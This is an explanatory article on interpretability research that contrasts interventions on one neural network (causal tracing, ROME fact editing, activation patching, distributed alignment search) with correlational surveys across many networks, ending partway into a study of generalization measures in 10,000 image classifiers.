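# Correlational and causal methods for studying the internals of neural networks across many models

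## Observing many networks and intervening on one

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. It is needed because the training procedure that engineers design determines how a network learns but leaves open what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

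Researchers have two broad methods for studying the internals of trained networks. They can change something inside one network and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also measure an internal property in many networks and see whether those that score high on it behave differently from those that score low. Geneticists use similar methods when they edit a gene in the laboratory or compare people who carry different versions of it.

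### Inside a trained network

A neural network takes numbers as input and does arithmetic on them in a series of layers to produce an output. For a language model, the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each value in one layer influences the values in the next. They start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's prediction with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model goes through trillions of these shifts, according to *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a Quanta Magazine interview with the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model that researchers save partway through training.

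*Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Unlike the weights, which are fixed once the model is trained, activations change with the input. Each layer produces a list of activations, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls a single entry in that list a neuron.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers also contain *attention heads*. A head decides how much each position in a text draws on each earlier position. Its attention from any one position adds up to one, so the values read as shares. Some heads follow a pattern simple enough to put in a phrase. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the token just before the current one, and scored each head h on a text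 of n tokens by

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summing over i = 2, …, n

where A_h(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. A head with a score of 1 would attend to the previous token and nothing else. The score is an example of an *internal measure*, meaning any quantity that a researcher computes from a model's weights or activations and not from its outputs. It describes where the head looks. As Trott notes, that alone does not establish what the head does for the model.

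### Why a second training run gives a different model

A *random seed* is the number that determines the random elements of a training run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two runs with the same code and texts but different seeds therefore differ in both. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that little things early in training can push a model in a direction from which it never recovers. The design of a transformer also doesn't fix where a given function is carried out. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the head that attends to the previous token may be the first in its layer in one run and the fifth in another.

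In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much such runs differ. They took Pythia, an openly released family of language models, and trained nine new copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, changing only the seed. Copies of the same size scored about equally well on multiple-choice tests, apart from two runs at the largest size in which training had become unstable. Their individual answers matched much less closely, with agreement at the end of training of roughly 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

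Models that do a task about equally well can also differ in how they do it internally. Statisticians call the collection of such models a *Rashomon set*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network describes one arbitrary member of this set, since another training run might have produced an equally good model with different internals.

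### The two designs

In an *intervention*, the unit of observation is a run of one model on one input. The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with one component forced to a different value, and compares the outputs. Mueller and colleagues write the result as an indirect effect,

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the chosen component, z₁ is its value in the normal run, z₂ is the value the researcher imposes, and m is a measurement of the output, such as the probability of the correct next word. The weights and the input are identical in both runs, so any difference in m must come from the change to z.

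The common techniques differ in their choice of z₂. *Ablation* removes the component's contribution by setting its value to zero or to something uninformative, such as its average over many inputs. *Activation patching* copies in the value the same component had on another input. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations.

In a survey, each observation is a whole model. The researcher assembles a *model population*, computes one internal measure and one measure of behaviour for each model, and correlates the two. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers. The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (a training setting that pulls weights towards zero). They trained each of these 18 combinations with every pairing of five seeds for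 the starting weights and three for the data order. They aimed to predict how each model would treat *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are of a kind absent from the training data, and they defend such prediction as a goal in its own right.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A neuron from a small language model can illustrate all three. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that are active on German text and quiet on English.

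Association is based on observation. The researchers recorded each neuron's activation on 10,000 samples of English and 10,000 of German, and looked for neurons whose activation was enough to tell the languages apart. When such a neuron's activation is high, the text is likely to be German. Pearl writes this kind of relationship as P(y | x), the probability of y given an observation of x.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value, and Pearl writes the probability of y after setting x as P(y | do(x)). The researchers fixed the neuron at its average value on English text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. This ablation tests whether the model's predictions depend on the neuron, which the recordings could not show.

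A counterfactual question is about a single past case. For example, if the model correctly predicted the last word of a German sentence, would it have failed on that sentence had the neuron been at its English level? Pearl remarks that nobody can re-run a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. A network's user can run the same sentence twice, so the third rung seems much easier to reach here than in medicine. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Position*. They say that one must state what stays fixed in a counterfactual, and that an answer for one input does not carry over to others without a model of the underlying structure.

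The German study shows why it matters what is held fixed. It separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from the indirect effect that passes through later layers. To isolate the indirect effect, the study ran the model with the neuron ablated, stored the later activations, and patched them into a second run in which the neuron was intact. The effect of removing the neuron therefore depends on whether the later layers are allowed to respond.

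Correlational evidence cannot settle a causal question, however much of it there is. The usual obstacle is a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both measured quantities and so can make them correlate without either causing the other. Suppose an early layer of the model detects German spelling and sends that signal along two routes, one to a neuron that responds to German text and another to the part of the model that predicts German words. The neuron's activation would then correlate strongly with German predictions, but holding it at a fixed value would not change them.

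Interpretability researchers do not always distinguish between correlational, interventional and counterfactual claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of about half allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted ordinary verbs (they count "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim), so it measures loose language more than wrong results.

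### Two kinds of correlation

In this field, "correlation" can mean a correlation across inputs within one model or a correlation across models. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, such as the tense of a verb or the language of a text. If it succeeds, the activations correlate with the property across inputs within that model. The search for German neurons used 20,000 samples, but they all came from one model, so they count as a single observation in a survey of models.

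A correlation across inputs within one model does not imply a correlation across models, or the reverse. Suppose someone retrained the German-reading model thirty times and found an equally sharp German neuron in every copy. The correlation across inputs would be strong in every copy, but no correlation could be computed across models because the neuron's sharpness would not vary. Its sharpness therefore could not explain why some copies read German better than others.

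The confounders differ as well. Within one model the weights are constant, so the confounders are features of the text. German samples, for example, might also have longer words or different subject matter. In a survey that gives every model the same test texts, the confounders are differences between the models. Model size is a likely confounder in Pythia. Trott found that attention to the previous token reaches a higher peak in the larger models, and van der Wal and colleagues found that the larger models are more accurate. If the sizes were pooled, previous-token attention would probably rise with accuracy even if the heads contributed nothing to accuracy.

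When researchers can measure the confounder, they can correct for it. Pearl gives the formula for a factor Z that affects both X and Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summing over the values z

In the Pythia case, this means comparing models of the same size, then averaging the results across sizes, weighted by how common each size is. The formula holds only if Z is the sole common cause, and Pearl warns that no data can confirm or refute that assumption in this simple set-up.

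Comparing models that differ only in their random seeds avoids much of the confounding, since their size, architecture and training texts are the same. Saphra argues in her Quanta interview that a correlation that survives such controls probably reflects a real link between structure and behaviour. That seems right, but the structure may not cause the behaviour. The seed affects everything inside a model, so some unmeasured structure that formed early in training could have produced both.

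### Present, used, needed

Many disputes about the internals of neural networks depend on which of three claims someone is making. The weakest is that a structure or a piece of information is *present* in a model. Probes can establish this, but often little more. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on a control dataset in which a linguistic property, such as tense, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a model can only use information that is extractable from its activations, but that extractable information may go unused.

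Whether a model *uses* the structure is a causal question, so testing it requires intervening on that model, but the results can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted their song at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits. In neural networks, the error can run in the opposite direction, because after an attention head is ablated, later components partly compensate for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input. A large effect may therefore overstate what a component normally does, and a small one may understate it. Even an accurate measurement shows only that the component matters, not what operation it performs.

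The strongest claim is that models of this kind *need* the structure, meaning that none could do the task as well without it. A *training-time intervention* tests this by altering training so that the structure cannot form, or forms more readily, and then measuring how well the resulting model performs. This is a better test than ablating the structure in a trained model, because the rest of that model formed around it, and a network that never had it might have learned another way to do the task. A survey can also help, mostly by refuting the claim, which takes only one network that does the task just as well without the structure. Finding the structure in every network surveyed is weaker evidence, because they may all have acquired it for the same incidental reason.

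### What each design costs

An intervention can give a detailed account of one model, down to which component matters on which sentence, but recent evidence suggests that this account may not extend far to other models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined 61 "model organisms", language models that researchers train to have some quirk in order to test interpretability tools. The models covered three families of quirk, two base architectures and seven training methods. How easily the tools could interpret a model depended heavily on how the researchers had built it, even among models that showed their quirk equally often. A training method that produced easily interpreted models for one quirk or architecture rarely kept its rank for another.

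A survey of many networks addresses that problem directly but reveals less about each network. Its internal measure has to mean the same thing in every network, and a position such as "the first head in layer three" does not. Researchers therefore have to define the measure by function, as Trott did with the previous-token score, and accept one or a few coarse numbers per network.

The computing power needed to survey many networks depends almost entirely on whether the researcher has to train them. Trott analyzed 576 saved models, covering nine seeds at four sizes with 16 checkpoints each, on a 2022 Mac laptop. This was possible because van der Wal and colleagues had already trained the models, using about 300 billion tokens of text per run, and released them. The group stopped at 410 million weights because it lacked the computing power to train larger models. It mentions one larger collection,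 ten copies of a model with seven billion weights, but the developers have not released it. Public collections of large models that differ only in seed are therefore scarce, and researchers surveying large models usually have to use whatever developers have published. Those models differ in size, data and training method simultaneously, which reintroduces the confounders.

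## Where a language model stores a fact: intervening on one model

A GPT-type language model will usually continue the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". It has no database to consult, so the fact must be stored in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, and used a form of activation patching that they call *causal tracing*. Later work has shown several ways in which experiments of this kind can mislead.

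### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

A transformer keeps a list of activations, the *hidden state*, for each token of the text. Every layer adds two things to it. The attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network inside the layer, adds the result of a computation on that token's state alone. For token i at layer l,

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

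where h is the hidden state, a is the contribution of attention and m is the contribution of the MLP. The model computes its prediction from the last token's state after the last layer. Information about the Space Needle therefore has to travel from the tokens of the name to the end of the sentence, and causal tracing is a way to find the states it passes through.

The method needs three runs of the model on the same sentence.

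1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the sentence normally and the researcher stores every hidden state.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the usual spread of those vectors, so the model can barely tell what the sentence is about and will probably answer wrongly.
3. In the *restored run*, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but forces one state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

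If the model answers "Seattle" again in the third run, that single state carried enough information to recover the answer. Meng and colleagues define the *total effect* as the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The *indirect effect* of a state is the probability of the right answer after that state is restored minus its probability in the corrupted run.

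*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean probability of 0.923 and a corrupted probability of 0.001 for the Space Needle sentence, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.600 (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599, or 65% of the total. If restoring a state at the word "in" raised the probability only to 0.002, its indirect effect would be 0.001, and we would conclude that little information about the city passes through it.

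Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, so the Space Needle is a much clearer case than most. States near the end of the network at the last token had large indirect effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer from those states. The group also discovered a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the average drop. When they restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately at this token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6.

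A further test supported the role of the MLPs. The group restored a state as before but froze the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition, so the restored state could not change their output. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. The early states seem to matter because the middle MLPs process them.

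From this the group proposed that middle-layer MLPs work like a lookup table, in which the subject's name is the key and its remembered properties are the value. They tested the idea by editing the table. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix W in one MLP to

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the pattern of activations that the subject produces inside the MLP, v is an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris", and C describes how such patterns usually vary. Multiplying out gives W′k = v, so the model now gives the new answer for that subject, and C keeps the disturbance to other facts small. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, editing the place that tracing had pointed to raised the rate at which the model gave the target answer from 22.2% to 99.8%.

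### Editing also works where tracing finds nothing

The successful edits confirm the location only if edits elsewhere would have failed. Hase and colleagues tested this separately for each fact in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly, traced each one through the MLP layers, and used ROME to overwrite it at each of nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact than at layers with a small one.

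They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the figure from 94.7% to 94.8%.

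ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28, so its failure there probably accounts for much of the 94.7% of variance that the choice of layer explains. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

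This check on an intervention was itself correlational. It tested whether, across facts, those with larger tracing effects at a layer were easier to edit there. Averaging over facts could not have revealed the problem, because on average tracing effects are large and edits work well in the same early-to-middle layers.

Both results can be true because they concern different causal quantities. In the notation for interventions, they are

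- tracing: P(true answer | noisy subject, do(state = its clean value))
- editing: P(false answer | normal subject, do(weights = edited weights))

Tracing and editing experiments differ in the input, the variable that the researcher sets, and the answer whose probability is measured. A large tracing effect means that a state carries information about the fact, while a large editing effect means that a change to the weights can override the answer the model would otherwise have given. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that, because every layer adds to the same running state, a strong enough addition at one layer may outweigh what the others contributed, wherever the original information came in. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

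In "fact forcing", an editing task much closer to tracing, the researchers edited the weights so that the model gave the true answer to the noisy input. Tracing results did predict editing success on this task, but they raised the variance explained by only about 3 percentage points. The mismatch in inputs and answers is therefore only a small part of the explanation, and most of it must be the difference between restoring an activation and rewriting a weight.

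Many researchers had confirmed that a component was responsible for a behaviour by altering the component and watching the behaviour change. The results from Hase and colleagues undermine this practice, because such a change is weak confirmation if altering many other components would have done the same. Their evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, and they do not conclude that tracing is useless.

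### Backup components can hide a cause

Causal tracing can also miss components that matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock was a cause.

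A network can contain redundant components. Suppose a neuron's activation is min(1, A₁ + A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the activations of two earlier neurons, both at 1. Ablating either one (setting it to 0) leaves the activation at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. Someone who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

In a related case, *preemption*, one cause keeps another from acting. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Researchers have found preemption in language models. In GPT-2 Small, for example, some attention heads copy a name into the answer, and backup heads do so if researchers ablate the first group. The partial compensation described in the previous section is an example of preemption.

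Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and test the rest again. Overdetermination requires a search over sets of components, and the number of sets grows too quickly to try them all. Mueller suggests a greedy search, more varied inputs, and testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and by inserting its activation where it is not. In the example above, raising A₁ from 0 to 1 while A₂ is at 0 takes the neuron from 0 to 1 and reveals the cause that ablation missed. Causal tracing already works in this direction, since it restores information to a damaged run. It misses the opposite case, in which two states are useful only together and restoring either one alone has no effect. Restoring several adjacent layers at once, as Hase and colleagues did, helps somewhat.

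It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs, though the concern about preemption has better support. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have the same effect, those effects usually add up, so each component is detectable.

### Activations that the model never produces

Every intervention puts the network into a state that it did not reach by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that the network often could not have reached that state by itself, contrary to what researchers normally assume.

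Suppose that the natural activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius r around zero. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the second produces (r, r), which never occurs naturally, even though each value is normal on its own, because it is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this sort takes activations outside their natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such departures in three widely used techniques.

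Such a departure is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix that maps the unusual part to zero, the rest of the network never receives it. The harmful case is one in which the unusual activation switches on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small example. A network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one of its units computes

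max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 on all four. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the two class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit outputs 0.5, and the network answers "A". This answer comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in recognising natural A inputs, even though the experiment looks like a success.

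An intervention can also look harmless on the inputs tested but change the answer on others. Nobody can rule this out, because that would mean testing every context. Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy for patches learned by training. They add a penalty that pulls the patched activations towards the average of natural activations with the same meaning. In a model with seven billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the patch less accurate. They note that this lowers the risk without removing it, and that they have no general test for which divergences are harmful.

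The same objection applies to causal tracing, because no real text produces the noisy vectors of the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues report that their results were similar under different kinds of noise, which is reassuring but does not show that the noisy states resemble natural ones.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

The risk is greatest when researchers patch only part of a component's activations. They do this because a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single neuron. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) searches for a direction along which patching changes the model's answer in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this search can succeed at a place the model does not use.

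Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input. For an input x the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is *dormant*, meaning that it stays at 0 on every input.

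Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which carries the input to the output. The patch moved the second unit away from zero because the first unit differs between the two inputs. Replacing both units with their full values from the other input gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

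Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences that name two people and break off before the last name. In one, Mary and John are at a store and John hands over a bottle of milk, so the right next word is "Mary". They searched the layer-8 MLP for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. A score of 100% would mean that the patch eliminated the model's average preference for the right name.

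| What the researchers patched | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole state at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the researchers remove the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. They could find an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the hidden state does pass the same tests, so the method can find something real.

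This may also explain the result of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction of an MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001 in every case. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer, whether or not that layer stores the fact.

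This interpretation is disputed. One could also describe the copying network as containing two working directions that cancel each other out, and Makelov and colleagues concede that in an example this small the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. But they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that works whichever description is right. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the copying network, patching the halfway direction raises the output by 4, patching the perpendicular direction within the same two units lowers it by 4, and patching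 both has no effect.

They therefore use the untrained whole-state patch as the reference for every learned patch. On one public benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the whole-state patch. Most of that excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the method but trained it to match the effect of the real input change instead of producing the largest possible effect. A larger effect from a learned patch is therefore not better evidence. Even the successful direction in the table is somewhat inflated by this standard, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole-state patch.

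### A cheaper approximation

Exact patching is expensive. With n inputs and k components, it takes about n × k runs of the model, which is also why ablating every head of a large model costs so much. *Attribution patching* replaces most of these runs with calculus. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure L changes with each activation c. If c* is the value to patch in, then

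effect of the patch ≈ (c* − c) × ∂L/∂c

One backward pass yields the gradients for all components at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the total as two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs. For 1,000 pairs and 500 components, that is 3,000 passes instead of roughly 500,000, one for each component and pair.

The formula assumes that the network's output changes in a straight line between the two values, which can be badly wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patches and found an R² of only 0.27, with effects overestimated by a factor of about two. In the worst case it examined, the true curve started steeply and then flattened, so the slope at the start gave too large an estimate. A later variant, used in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*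 (2025), takes gradients at several points between the two values and is more accurate. Given these errors, attribution patching seems best suited to producing a shortlist to check with real patches.

### What a successful intervention licenses

Although interventions can go wrong in many ways, Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need them because observation alone cannot rule out a confounder. Results based only on correlations can fail when someone relies on them. As an example, Joshi and colleagues point to probes that read a property accurately even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

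If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, a researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other routes may be equally sufficient. Nor does it show that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt, because ablations can have different effects on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the Space Needle example, causal tracing shows that restoring certain states is enough to bring "Seattle" back in a damaged run, but that is not enough evidence to conclude that the model stores the fact there.

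Some researchers reply that none of this matters if a method works on well-chosen practical tasks. Fact editing seems to support them, since ROME overwrites facts whether or not tracing found the right layer. Joshi and colleagues answer that practical success doesn't show where a method will stop working, and they cite work in which model edits reverted when someone rephrased the prompt. This is a good argument against relying on an edit in untested conditions, but it has less force when someone can test the edit in the setting where it will be used.

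Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten well-known papers to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, they list three such assumptions: the chosen components include all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers had a section setting out its assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five treated a good score, such as a large patching effect, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so to some extent. The other two, one by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

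Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the field. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but the coders read only abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The number of papers that substituted a score for an argument ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. A paper's conclusions can also be right even if it lacks the section. Lin and Liu ask only that authors say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. For a learned patch, testing the second assumption on their list takes only one more patch, of the whole state at the same site.

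## Which properties of a network's weights predict its test error: a survey of 10,000 networks

Two image classifiers can both label every training picture correctly and still make different numbers of mistakes on new pictures. A network's *generalization gap* is its error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data. Each network has only one gap, so finding out why some gaps are smaller than others requires comparing many networks. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) points out that predicting the gap would also have a practical benefit, because engineers would not need to hold back labelled data for testing.

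In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks (a type suited to images) and tested about 40 measures as predictors of the gap between training and test error. They added two controls because a plain correlation could be misleading, but later studies suggest that these controls were too weak.

### A grid of comparable networks

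The group varied seven *hyperparameters*, settings an engineer chooses before training. These were the network's depth and width, which fix its shape, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), the learning rate (the size of each update), the batch size (the number of examples per update), weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The group tried three values of each and trained a network for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Five repetitions of the experiment and one run on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

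The researchers stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, the networks that learned faster would have fitted the data more closely, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test error. They also left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures). Networks trained with augmentation generalize better but often cannot fit their training data fully, so any measure that correlated with augmentation would have looked like a good predictor. Almost all the networks ended with over 99% training accuracy, so the gap nearly equals the test error.

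### Norms, sharpness and the course of training

Many of the measures come from theorems that put an upper limit on the gap. The limit rises with some property of the network, such as the size of its weights. For real networks these limits are nearly always too loose to be informative, so we can't tell from the theorems alone which property matters.

The simplest measures are the number of weights and the *parameter norm*, the sum of their squares. The *spectral* measures take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiply these factors together. The *path norm* multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, then adds up the products. Another measure is the distance between the starting and final weights.

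*Sharpness* is how much the training loss rises when someone changes the weights slightly. The intuition is that new data shifts the loss surface a little, and this shift barely changes the loss of a network in a flat region. But sharpness depends on how one scales the changes. For example, a network might multiply its input by two weights, u and v. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs. Adding 0.1 to each weight turns the product into 1.21 in the first case and 2.02 in the second, so the second network looks sharper although it computes the same function. Raising each weight by 10% gives 1.21 in both cases. Jiang and colleagues tried both kinds of change. For relative changes, their measure is the inverse of the largest change that keeps the training error at or below 10%.

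The last group of measures describes the training run. It includes how many steps are needed to reach a given loss and how much the gradient varies between batches at the end of training.

### Rank correlation and Simpson's paradox

To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues used *Kendall's rank correlation*. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Then

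τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A measure scores 1 if it ranks the networks in the same order as their test error, −1 if it ranks them in the reverse order, and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to test error. The score depends only on order, so a measure with values in the millions can be compared with an error rate in per cent.

But τ controls for nothing. Suppose we have three shallow networks and three deep ones.

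| | Measure | Error gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Deep | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6 |

Within each group, the gap rises by one point whenever the measure rises by one, so the correlation is +1. Across all six networks, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is about −0.79. Kendall's τ is also negative, at (6 − 9) / 15 = −0.2, because the six pairs within groups are in the same order and the nine pairs across groups are in the opposite order.

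This reversal is *Simpson's paradox*. Depth is a confounder because the deep networks have both higher measures and smaller gaps. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would try to raise the measure, and if the relation within each group is causal, that would make every network worse. Pearl's correction for a measured confounder compares networks of the same depth, then averages across depths, which gives the right sign.

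### Two ways to control for hyperparameters

The group's first control is to compute τ only among networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. For learning rate, for instance, there are 729 sets of three networks that share the other six settings. Averaging τ over these sets gives a score ψ for learning rate, and averaging the seven such scores gives

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

This discards most of the data, since only 15,309 of the roughly 2.4 million pairs formed by the 2,187 networks differ in exactly one setting. But the six settings that each pair shares cannot confound the comparison. The group gave the example of a hypothetical measure that reflects depth perfectly and is otherwise random. On their networks, it would have a fairly good τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

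The setting that differs can still be a confounder. A higher learning rate might make networks flatter and separately make them generalize better. Then ψ for learning rate would be high even if flatness had no effect on generalization.

The second control, a *conditional mutual information* test, addresses that case. For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which has the higher measure and V_g which has the larger gap. The score is

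Î(S) = I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

where S is a set of hyperparameters whose values we know for both networks. H is our remaining uncertainty about which gap is larger, and I is the part of it that V_μ removes. The score runs from 0, when the measure adds nothing to what the hyperparameters already told us, to 1. In the six-network example, V_μ removes about 3% of the uncertainty if we know nothing else, and all of it once we know the depths. The group computed the score for every S of up to two hyperparameters and kept the lowest. A measure that correlates with the gap only because depth influences both should drop to zero when S contains depth.

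At least five hyperparameters can still confound the result of this test. Conditioning on all seven was impossible because each combination of settings had only one network, so nothing would be left to vary. The test also ignores direction, so a measure that reliably predicts the wrong direction scores as well as one that reliably predicts the right one.

### Which measures did well

These are the CIFAR-10 results for selected measures. The last row is a benchmark that ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise of about two percentage points.

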